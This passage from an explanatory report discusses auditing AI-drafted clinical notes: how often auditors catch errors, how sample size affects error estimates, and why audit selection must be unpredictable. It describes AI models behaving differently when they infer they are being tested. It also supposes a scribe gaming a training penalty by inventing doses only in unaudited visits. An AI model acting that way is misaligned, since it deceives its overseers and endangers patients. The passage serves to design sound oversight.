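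The 90% is an assumption. The detector built by Yang and colleagues came close to it on agents' reports, but the physicians who edited AI-drafted messages in the experiment by Biro and colleagues fixed only 25% to 35% of the planted errors. If the auditors found 30%, the chance of finding at least one of 100 errors would fall to 78%. The hospital would also think its notes had about a third as many errors as they did, unless it knew how much its auditors missed, which it could measure by planting errors in some of the notes they check.

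The accuracy of an estimated error rate depends more on the number of visits audited than on the percentage. Suppose 20% of signed notes contain an error, and auditors recognise 90% of the faulty notes with no false alarms. A hospital that audits 500 of 10,000 visits can estimate the error rate to within about 4 percentage points. A clinic that audits 50 of 1,000 visits also audits 5%, but its estimate could be off by about 12 points.

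Neither the software nor the doctor should be able to predict which visits the hospital will audit. A doctor who knows which notes will be audited has a reason to check those carefully and hurry through the rest. Smyth and colleagues warn that AI models may also behave differently when they infer that someone is testing them. If good behaviour is limited to the audited visits, the audit will show a low error rate however bad the other notes are. The safest order is to keep every recording until the doctor has signed the note, then choose the audit sample at random and delete the other recordings, within any legal limits on keeping them.

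A developer could also use the audits in training, so that auditing 5% of the sources influences all the notes. Suppose a scribe gains 1 point for each invented dose that nobody discovers. With a 4.5% chance of discovery, the penalty has to exceed about 21 points (0.955 ÷ 0.045) for inventing doses to lower the scribe's expected score. If the scribe could predict which visits the hospital would audit, it could avoid the penalty by inventing doses only in the others.
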